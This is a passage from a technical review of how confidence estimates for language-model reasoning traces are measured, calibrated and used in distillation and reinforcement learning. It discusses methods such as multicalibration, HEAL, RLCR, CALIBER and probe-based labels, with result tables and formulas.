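The new method's calibration errors are far lower, but its Brier scores improve much less, and self-evaluation has a slightly better Brier score on BIG-Bench Hard. The new method also learned from labelled answers to the same kind of question, which by itself would bring its average confidence close to its accuracy. When Mao and colleagues varied the number of formulas, the best setting had a calibration error of 0.020, a Brier score of 0.234 and an AUROC of only 0.617. Giving the model's average accuracy as the confidence for every question would produce a calibration error of 0 and, if that accuracy is between 50% and 70%, a Brier score between 0.21 and 0.25. The method's estimates are well calibrated, but they do little to separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

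### Errors that cancel within a group

A confidence score can be calibrated on average but miscalibrated for every kind of trace it covers. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, found an example among Qwen3-8B's answers to computer-security questions. Answers with a confidence between 70% and 80% looked well calibrated overall, with an average confidence of 76.1% and an accuracy of 74.7%. But accuracy was 50.0% when the model had considered several plausible answers in its trace and 90.6% when it had not, while average confidence was about 76% in both cases.

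Their correction, called multicalibration, starts from any confidence score and a set of overlapping groups. Some groups are topics. Others are traits of the reasoning, such as expressing uncertainty or independently checking a step, which a language model identifies by answering fixed questions about each trace. The program looks for the combination of group g and confidence level v with the largest value of

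$$\Pr[\text{score}=v,\;g]\,(v-u)^2$$

where u is the actual accuracy in that combination. It replaces v with u there, and repeats until no large gaps remain. The Brier scores on new answers from four tests of knowledge and reasoning were:

| Correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| By confidence level only | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
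| By topic | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| By topic and traits of the reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Ordinary recalibration (second row) produces most of the improvement. Using traits of the reasoning lowers the score by a further 4.5% to 15.0% compared with using topics alone. Fedorova and colleagues only need these traits to occur alongside errors often enough to be useful, and do not assume that a trace faithfully describes how the model reached its answer. The method also needs labelled answers that resemble those it will later score.

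### Models that miss their own errors while writing

Stated confidence would be more useful if it fell when a model made a mistake. Theron tested whether it does in four ordinary models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Phi-4, using mathematics problems that each model sometimes solved and sometimes failed. After every step, the model stated its confidence in that step and its confidence that everything so far was correct. Claude Opus 5.5 then located the first error in each trace without seeing these ratings. In a separate check on 100 flawed solutions with human labels, it found the exact step in 85.

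Across 2,017 traces with errors, the models' confidence hardly changed. At the first wrong step, their average confidence that everything so far was correct ranged from 95.1% to 99.9%. Confidence dropped by ten points or more in 8.7% of Llama's errors and in at most 1.6% of the other models' errors. Llama's confidence also dropped that much at 4.1% of comparable steps without an error.

Later steps are more likely to follow an error, so a rating that simply fell with each step would appear to detect mistakes. The step number alone had an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.74. When Theron compared only steps at the same position, the models' ratings scored between 0.500 and 0.561, close to chance. The models also failed to combine their ratings across steps. Five steps at 95% each should leave a 77% chance that all are correct, but the models' confidence in the whole chain stayed almost equal to their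 confidence in the latest step.

The models did respond to low confidence ratings supplied from outside. When the researcher replaced the ratings after a wrong step with 10%, Llama reached the right answer 20.8% of the time, compared with 10.6% after a rating of 95%. For Phi-4, the figures were 24.5% and 2.0%. A 10% rating after a correct step reduced Llama's success rate from 81.8% to 68.8%. So these models could correct some of their errors but did not notice when they needed to.

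These four models repeatedly gave ratings of 95% whether or not the steps were sound, which is a reason for caution with any trace that carries the writer's own ratings. None of the four is a reasoning model trained to write long, self-checking traces, and such models might do better.

### When the chain comes from a closed teacher

Commercial services often return only text, so a developer can estimate confidence only by sampling repeatedly or prompting the model for a confidence rating. If the service hides the full trace, the developer may be able to compare only the final answers of those samples. Resampling a single step requires a service that will continue a partial trace. With traces as long as DeepSeek's, ten samples per question come to more than 50,000 tokens.

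A developer could instead have an open model score the teacher's text by the probabilities it assigns to the tokens, as in the method for tracing sentences back to a teacher. This score measures how likely the text is under the scoring model, which has no direct connection to the teacher's confidence. A weak scorer may assign a low probability to a clever and correct step, and a scorer that shares the shop model's habit would assign a high probability to "which is $20". If the scorer is the future student, the score is still useful because it measures how far the text is from what the student would write.

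A classifier trained to predict correctness from text avoids this problem because its score depends on labelled outcomes. In the comparison by Khanmohammadi and colleagues, text-based estimators ranked answers better than those that read hidden states, so losing access to a model's internals may matter less than it seems. To train such a classifier for a closed teacher, a developer would need a few thousand of the teacher's traces with known outcomes, including the wrong ones that the final-answer filter normally discards.

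## Using confidence when training the student

A developer who can estimate how likely each trace is to be correct can use the estimates to select or weight the student's training traces. The estimates can also serve as training targets, so that the student learns to state how likely its own answers are to be correct.

### Choosing traces by confidence

Selection by confidence is most attractive where known answers are scarce. Stoisser, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Label-Free Biological Reasoning Synthetic Dataset Creation via Uncertainty Filtering*, asked models whether suppressing one gene raises, lowers or does not change the activity of another. Each true answer takes days of laboratory work. The teacher, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote a main trace r₀ for each question and k = 8 more with random variation. The uncertainty score was

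$$U=\frac{2}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(1-\text{sim}(r_0,r_i)\big)\cdot\text{PPL}(r_0)$$

where sim is similarity in meaning and PPL is the teacher's perplexity on its own trace. For each of the three predicted outcomes, the researchers kept the 10% of traces with the lowest scores. They then fine-tuned a separate student, Qwen3-32B:

| Training data | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Random tenth of the traces | 48% |
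| All 48,000 traces | 52% |
| Least uncertain tenth | 57% |
| Answer-conditioned traces, filtered with known answers | 62% |

The student also outperformed its teacher, which scored 50%. But selection only raised the share of traces with correct predictions from 42% to 45%, so most of the kept traces still ended in a wrong prediction.

Selecting the least uncertain 10% of traces overall, without regard to outcome, worked poorly. Most gene pairs show no change, but the teacher was less certain when it predicted no change. Only 6% of the selected traces about unaffected genes gave the right answer, compared with 19% when selecting by outcome.

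Agreement filters also remove hard questions. Suppose a developer keeps a question only if at least 8 of the teacher's 10 attempts agree. A question the teacher solves 95% of the time passes 99% of the time, while one it solves 60% of the time passes with the right answer only 17% of the time. A question on which the teacher makes the same mistake 95% of the time also passes 99% of the time, with a wrong answer. The student therefore sees few questions on which doubt is justified, but still trains on the teacher's most consistent errors.

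Kajitsuka and colleagues tested a similar rule, which keeps only the questions that two teachers both solve. It removed 12.7% of the largest teacher's examples and lowered the average accuracy of that teacher's students by 3.6 points. For the smallest teacher, it removed 4.8% of the examples and lowered average accuracy by 1.8 points.

Developers can also use agreement to screen problems invented by a model. In *CoT-Self-Instruct* (2025), a model writes a problem together with its answer, then solves the problem several times. The developers drop the problem if the majority answer differs from the original one. This catches badly posed problems, but it can also discard a hard problem whose original answer was right.

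### Training on the majority answer

*Learning from Consensus and Disagreement* (Guo, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a model trains on its own majority answers. The same model was both teacher and student. It attempted each mathematics problem ten times, and the researchers put one trace that reached the most common answer into the teacher's prompt. The student then learned from this teacher through on-policy distillation.

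With Qwen3-4B, this raised average accuracy on five competitions from 52.0% to 53.7%, but on one of them accuracy rose early and then fell sharply as training continued. Accuracy there stayed much steadier when the researchers used known answers to remove problems whose majority answer was wrong. Doubling the attempts from five to ten barely helped a smaller model, whose accuracy rose from 35.05% to 35.26%.

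Guo and colleagues' remedy also uses the minority answers. It penalises the student if a minority trace becomes more probable than it was before training. This raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average to 54.6% and made the late decline more gradual. They keep the penalty weak because a minority trace may be correct when the majority is wrong.

Discarding all disagreement can lower the student's accuracy. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), which also used one model as both teacher and student, raised accuracy on a mathematics competition from 66.0% to 76.5% with a similar method. Leaving out the student's minority-answer attempts reduced this to 73.0%, and ordinary fine-tuning on the majority solution reached only 67.4%.

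### Giving uncertain traces less weight

A developer can keep every trace but let doubtful ones count less. Xie, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation*, call their version CoPeD. It calculates the student's loss on the trace, L_r, and on the answer, L_a, and gives example i the weight

$$w_i=\text{softmax}_i\left(-\frac{L_r^{(i)}+L_a^{(i)}+\left|L_r^{(i)}-L_a^{(i)}\right|}{\tau}\right)$$

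The softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and τ controls how much the weights differ. The sum of the two losses plus their absolute difference is twice the larger loss, so an example's weight depends only on the larger of its two losses. At τ = 5, an example with losses of 0.5 on the trace and 2.0 on the answer gets 55% of the weight of an example with losses of 0.5 and 0.1.

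The teacher was GPT-3.5 Turbo and the main student was LLaMA2-7B. Weighting alone raised the student's accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard from 58.5% to 60.9%. The full method, which also trains the student to correct wrong traces, reached 69.8%. Across five tests, the full method averaged 52.9% and the best rival method averaged 49.9%. With Mistral-7B as the student, the same rival scored slightly higher than the full method, 61.6% to 61.2%.

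These weights measure how easily the student can predict the text, which is only loosely related to whether the text is true. A mistake that the teacher and student share has a low loss, so it gets more weight than a sound but unfamiliar argument. CoPeD also relies on known answers to sort the teacher's traces into right and wrong.

*LARK* (2026) describes several methods that use the student's probabilities to choose among correct traces for the same question. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) uses these probabilities to choose a teacher, based on only 200 sample traces from each candidate, and the teachers it chose were nearly as good as the best available. These methods estimate how well a text will teach a particular student, so a good score is not evidence that the reasoning is sound.

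### Repairing traces where the teacher hesitates

Zhang and colleagues developed HEAL for problems that a teacher repeatedly fails. It uses the teacher's uncertainty to choose where to intervene in a failed trace. The teacher, Qwen3-32B, first attempted 919 old AIME problems 30 times each. For problems with at most one success, the researchers took ten failed traces and calculated the entropy of the teacher's token probabilities at each step. They cut each trace just before the largest jump in entropy within its first third. The teacher then continued the trace with the correct answer in its prompt.

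The continuations are answer-conditioned, so they may leap to the answer without deriving it. To catch such leaps, HEAL calculates a suspicion ratio for each step s_t:

$$R_t=\frac{\text{PPL}(s_t)}{\text{NLL}(a\mid q,s_{\le t})+0.01}$$

The numerator is high when the step is unexpected. NLL is the teacher's negative log-probability for the correct answer a, given the question q and the trace up to that step, so it is low when the answer has become obvious. An ordinary step with a perplexity of 2 and an NLL of 1 scores about 2, while an unexpected step that reveals the answer, with a perplexity of 6 and an NLL of 0.05, scores 100. The researchers removed the 20% of traces with the highest peaks, then trained the student in three stages, adding the repaired traces last.

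The results below are for a separate student, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, in percent:

| Training data | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|
| Correct traces from 30 attempts per problem | 32.9 | 54.1 |
| Correct traces, with extra attempts to match HEAL's budget | 34.2 | 56.5 |
| HEAL | 54.0 | 62.3 |
| HEAL, repairing from a random step | 50.2 | 57.9 |
| HEAL without these repairs | 42.3 | 58.4 |
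| HEAL without the suspicion filter | 42.1 | 58.1 |

Using entropy to choose where to repair a trace raised scores by about four points on each test. The OlympiadBench result is more reliable because that test has 675 problems, while AIME has 30. On OlympiadBench, random repair did no better than no repair.

These gains seem to conflict with the harm that Lee and colleagues found in answer-conditioned traces. HEAL uses hints only on hard problems, keeps the teacher's own opening and filters the result, any of which could explain the difference. But the filter is imperfect. GPT-5.4 found serious flaws in 8 of 30 repaired traces sampled before filtering and 3 of 30 sampled after. It also judged 13 of 30 rejected traces acceptable.

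Entropy also shows where the teacher was uncertain, which may not be where it made a mistake. If the teacher makes a familiar mistake with full confidence, entropy doesn't jump there, so the repair may start after the mistake and leave it in place.

### Why a squared-error reward favours honesty

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards only the answer, whatever confidence the model states. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a penalty based on the Brier score. The model writes an answer and a confidence q, and receives

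$$R=c-(q-c)^2$$

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R]=p-p(1-q)^2-(1-p)q^2=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero only when q equals p, so the expected score is highest when the model states its true probability of being right. A model that is right 70% of the time has an expected score of 0.49 if it states 70%, and 0.40 if it states 100%. When q equals p, the expected score is p², which grows with p, so the model also scores higher by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

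Both parts of the reward are necessary, because with the penalty alone a model could give an absurd answer, state 0% confidence and get a perfect score. A logarithmic penalty has a similar flaw even when the model also earns a point for each right answer. An honest model with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence would earn 0. Under the squared penalty, the honest model would average 0.25 and the deliberately wrong answer would still earn 0.

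### RLCR on reading and mathematics

Damani and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). They trained Qwen2.5-7B without a teacher on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the answers to many questions would be uncertain. After answering, the model wrote a short analysis of its uncertainty and then stated its confidence.

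One baseline was ordinary reinforcement learning. Another added a second full-sized model, trained to predict whether the first one's answers were right.

| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
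| The same with a second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis did. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09. Asking the ordinary model to write an analysis lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. On unfamiliar tests, the RLCR model's error was still large, and it sometimes gave high confidence to several incompatible answers to the same question.

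In a separate experiment on mathematics, Damani and colleagues added a warm-up before RLCR. They had the untrained model solve 500 problems and a teacher model, DeepSeek-R1, analyse how uncertain the solutions were, then fine-tuned the model on the results. This version had the lowest calibration error, 0.08 on mathematics and 0.18 on other subjects, compared with 0.10 and 0.25 for RLCR alone. But its accuracy on the other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the warm-up. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning made the model forget some of what it knew.

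### Confidence before and after reasoning

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) asks a model for two confidence estimates and trains each on its own target. After reading only the question, the model estimates how often it would solve it. After writing an answer, it estimates how likely that answer is to be right. If six of eight attempts at a question are right, the target for the first estimate is 75% for all eight. The target for the second is 100% for the six right attempts and 0% for the two wrong ones.

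The researchers trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on mathematics problems with numerical answers. At first they rewarded only the early estimate (and correct formatting), because when they trained everything together it collapsed to a few values. They compared CALIBER with simplified versions of earlier methods under the same training conditions. The scores come from the estimate made after reasoning, except in the row for the method that asks only beforehand:

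| Method | 7B calibration error | 7B AUROC | 30B calibration error | 30B AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.211 | 0.502 | 0.162 | 0.528 |
| RLCR | 0.092 | 0.753 | 0.029 | 0.807 |
| Confidence before reasoning only | 0.070 | 0.681 | 0.023 | 0.508 |
| Confidence after, on a mix of both targets | 0.059 | 0.780 | 0.027 | 0.811 |
| CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.806 | 0.022 | 0.797 |

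The 30-billion-parameter model that gave its confidence only beforehand was well calibrated, but its confidence scores barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. CALIBER's advantage over RLCR is clear for the smaller model and slight for the larger. All these figures may be somewhat too favorable, because the researchers used the same test questions to choose which checkpoint to report.

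Swapping the two targets tests the main idea more directly. On mathematics, the swap slightly lowered the smaller model's calibration error, from 0.028 to 0.024, but raised the larger model's from 0.022 to 0.087. On all three unfamiliar tests, both models had lower calibration error with matched targets. On GPQA, the larger model's error was 0.025 with matched targets and 0.143 with swapped ones.

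### Whether calibration costs accuracy

A common objection is that a model trained to be honest about its confidence will answer fewer questions correctly. The derivation shows that RLCR's reward gives no incentive for this, but training could still have side effects. The table compares accuracy after ordinary reinforcement learning with accuracy after calibration training, in percent:

| Calibration training | Test | Ordinary | Calibrated |
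|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR on HotpotQA, 7B | HotpotQA | 63.0 | 62.1 |
| RLCR on mathematics, 7B | Mathematics | 72.9 | 72.7 |
| RLCR on mathematics, 7B | Five other tests | 52.5 | 50.9 |
| CALIBER, 7B | Mathematics | 78.9 | 78.0 |
| CALIBER, 30B | Mathematics | 83.3 | 81.7 |
| CALIBER, 30B | GPQA | 59.9 | 58.0 |
| RLCR, 30B | GPQA | 59.9 | 42.8 |

On the material used for training, the loss was between 0.2 and 1.6 points. The serious evidence for the objection is the 17-point loss in the last row, from Finlay and colleagues' run of RLCR. The same model lost less than a point on mathematics, and their 7-billion-parameter RLCR model lost nothing on GPQA. The reward therefore doesn't seem to make large losses inevitable, but a developer who tests only on the training subject could miss one.

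### Training stated confidence on a hidden-state probe

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* trains a probe on 10,000 TriviaQA questions with known answers. The probe uses the model's hidden state just before it writes an answer to predict whether that answer will be right. The reasoning model then writes 20 traces per question, and a program replaces every confidence number in them with the probe's score. The method doesn't use reinforcement learning.

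In one trace, Qwen3-14B wrongly names York instead of Glasgow as the first British European City of Culture, with 85% confidence. The program changes 85 to 66 and leaves the rest of the text alone. Another model rejects traces whose wording no longer fits the new number, such as "definitely true" next to 35%. The researchers fine-tuned the base version of Qwen3-14B on 10,000 of these traces, so the teacher and student came from the same model family. They gave the confidence tokens extra weight in the loss.

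| Source of the confidence label | Calibration error on TriviaQA | Average on three other sets |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no fine-tuning | 0.178 | 0.542 |
| Model's own stated confidence | 0.159 | 0.522 |
| Share of attempts with the same answer | 0.063 | 0.236 |
| Share of attempts that were right | 0.093 | 0.227 |
| Probe score for the trace | 0.024 | 0.113 |
| Average probe score for the question | 0.012 | 0.099 |

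Accuracy rose by about two points, but it also rose when the confidence labels stayed unchanged, so the probe wasn't the cause.

Measured accuracy, the share of attempts that are right, is the kind of label CaOPD uses. It estimates a question's difficulty more accurately than the probe does, but training on it produced a worse-calibrated student. To find out why, the researchers combined the two. Labels that kept the probe's ranking of the traces but took their values from measured accuracy gave an error of 0.145 on the other sets. Labels that used the accuracy ranking and the probe's values gave 0.233. They think this is because the probe reads information already in the model's hidden state, which the student can learn to report, while measured accuracy also varies for reasons the hidden state doesn't reflect, and the student can only memorise that variation question by question.

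The probe is good at identifying which questions the model can answer but weak at picking the right answer among several attempts. It also misses confident misconceptions. In a multiple-choice version, the model sometimes chose the same wrong answer whatever the order of the options, and the probe gave these wrong answers an average score of 67%.

### Training without known answers

HEAL, CoPeD, RLCR and CALIBER compare answers with known ones during training, so they cannot be applied directly to questions without known answers. The probe needs known answers only during its own training and could then score traces on questions without them, but this works only if its scores remain accurate on those questions. The scores stayed fairly accurate on other factual questions. On MATH-500 they were still useful for ranking answers, but they did not match how often the answers were actually correct.

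Confidence labels can be based on agreement among answers, without knowing which answers are correct. In the table above, such labels more than halved the error on unfamiliar questions. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) uses agreement among ten answers to teach a model verbal hedges instead of numbers. *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026) has a model generate its own confidence labels at points within a trace and trains it to predict those labels without imitating the trace. But a student trained on labels based on agreement may learn to be confident in the errors its teacher makes most consistently.

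In RLCR and CALIBER, c depends only on the final answer, so a flawed positive counts as a full success. A student trained this way can be well calibrated when it states 90% confidence in its answers, even if far fewer than 90% of its arguments are sound. Training it to report confidence in its arguments would require reliable labels for the steps, which are hardest to get for long proofs and medical explanations.
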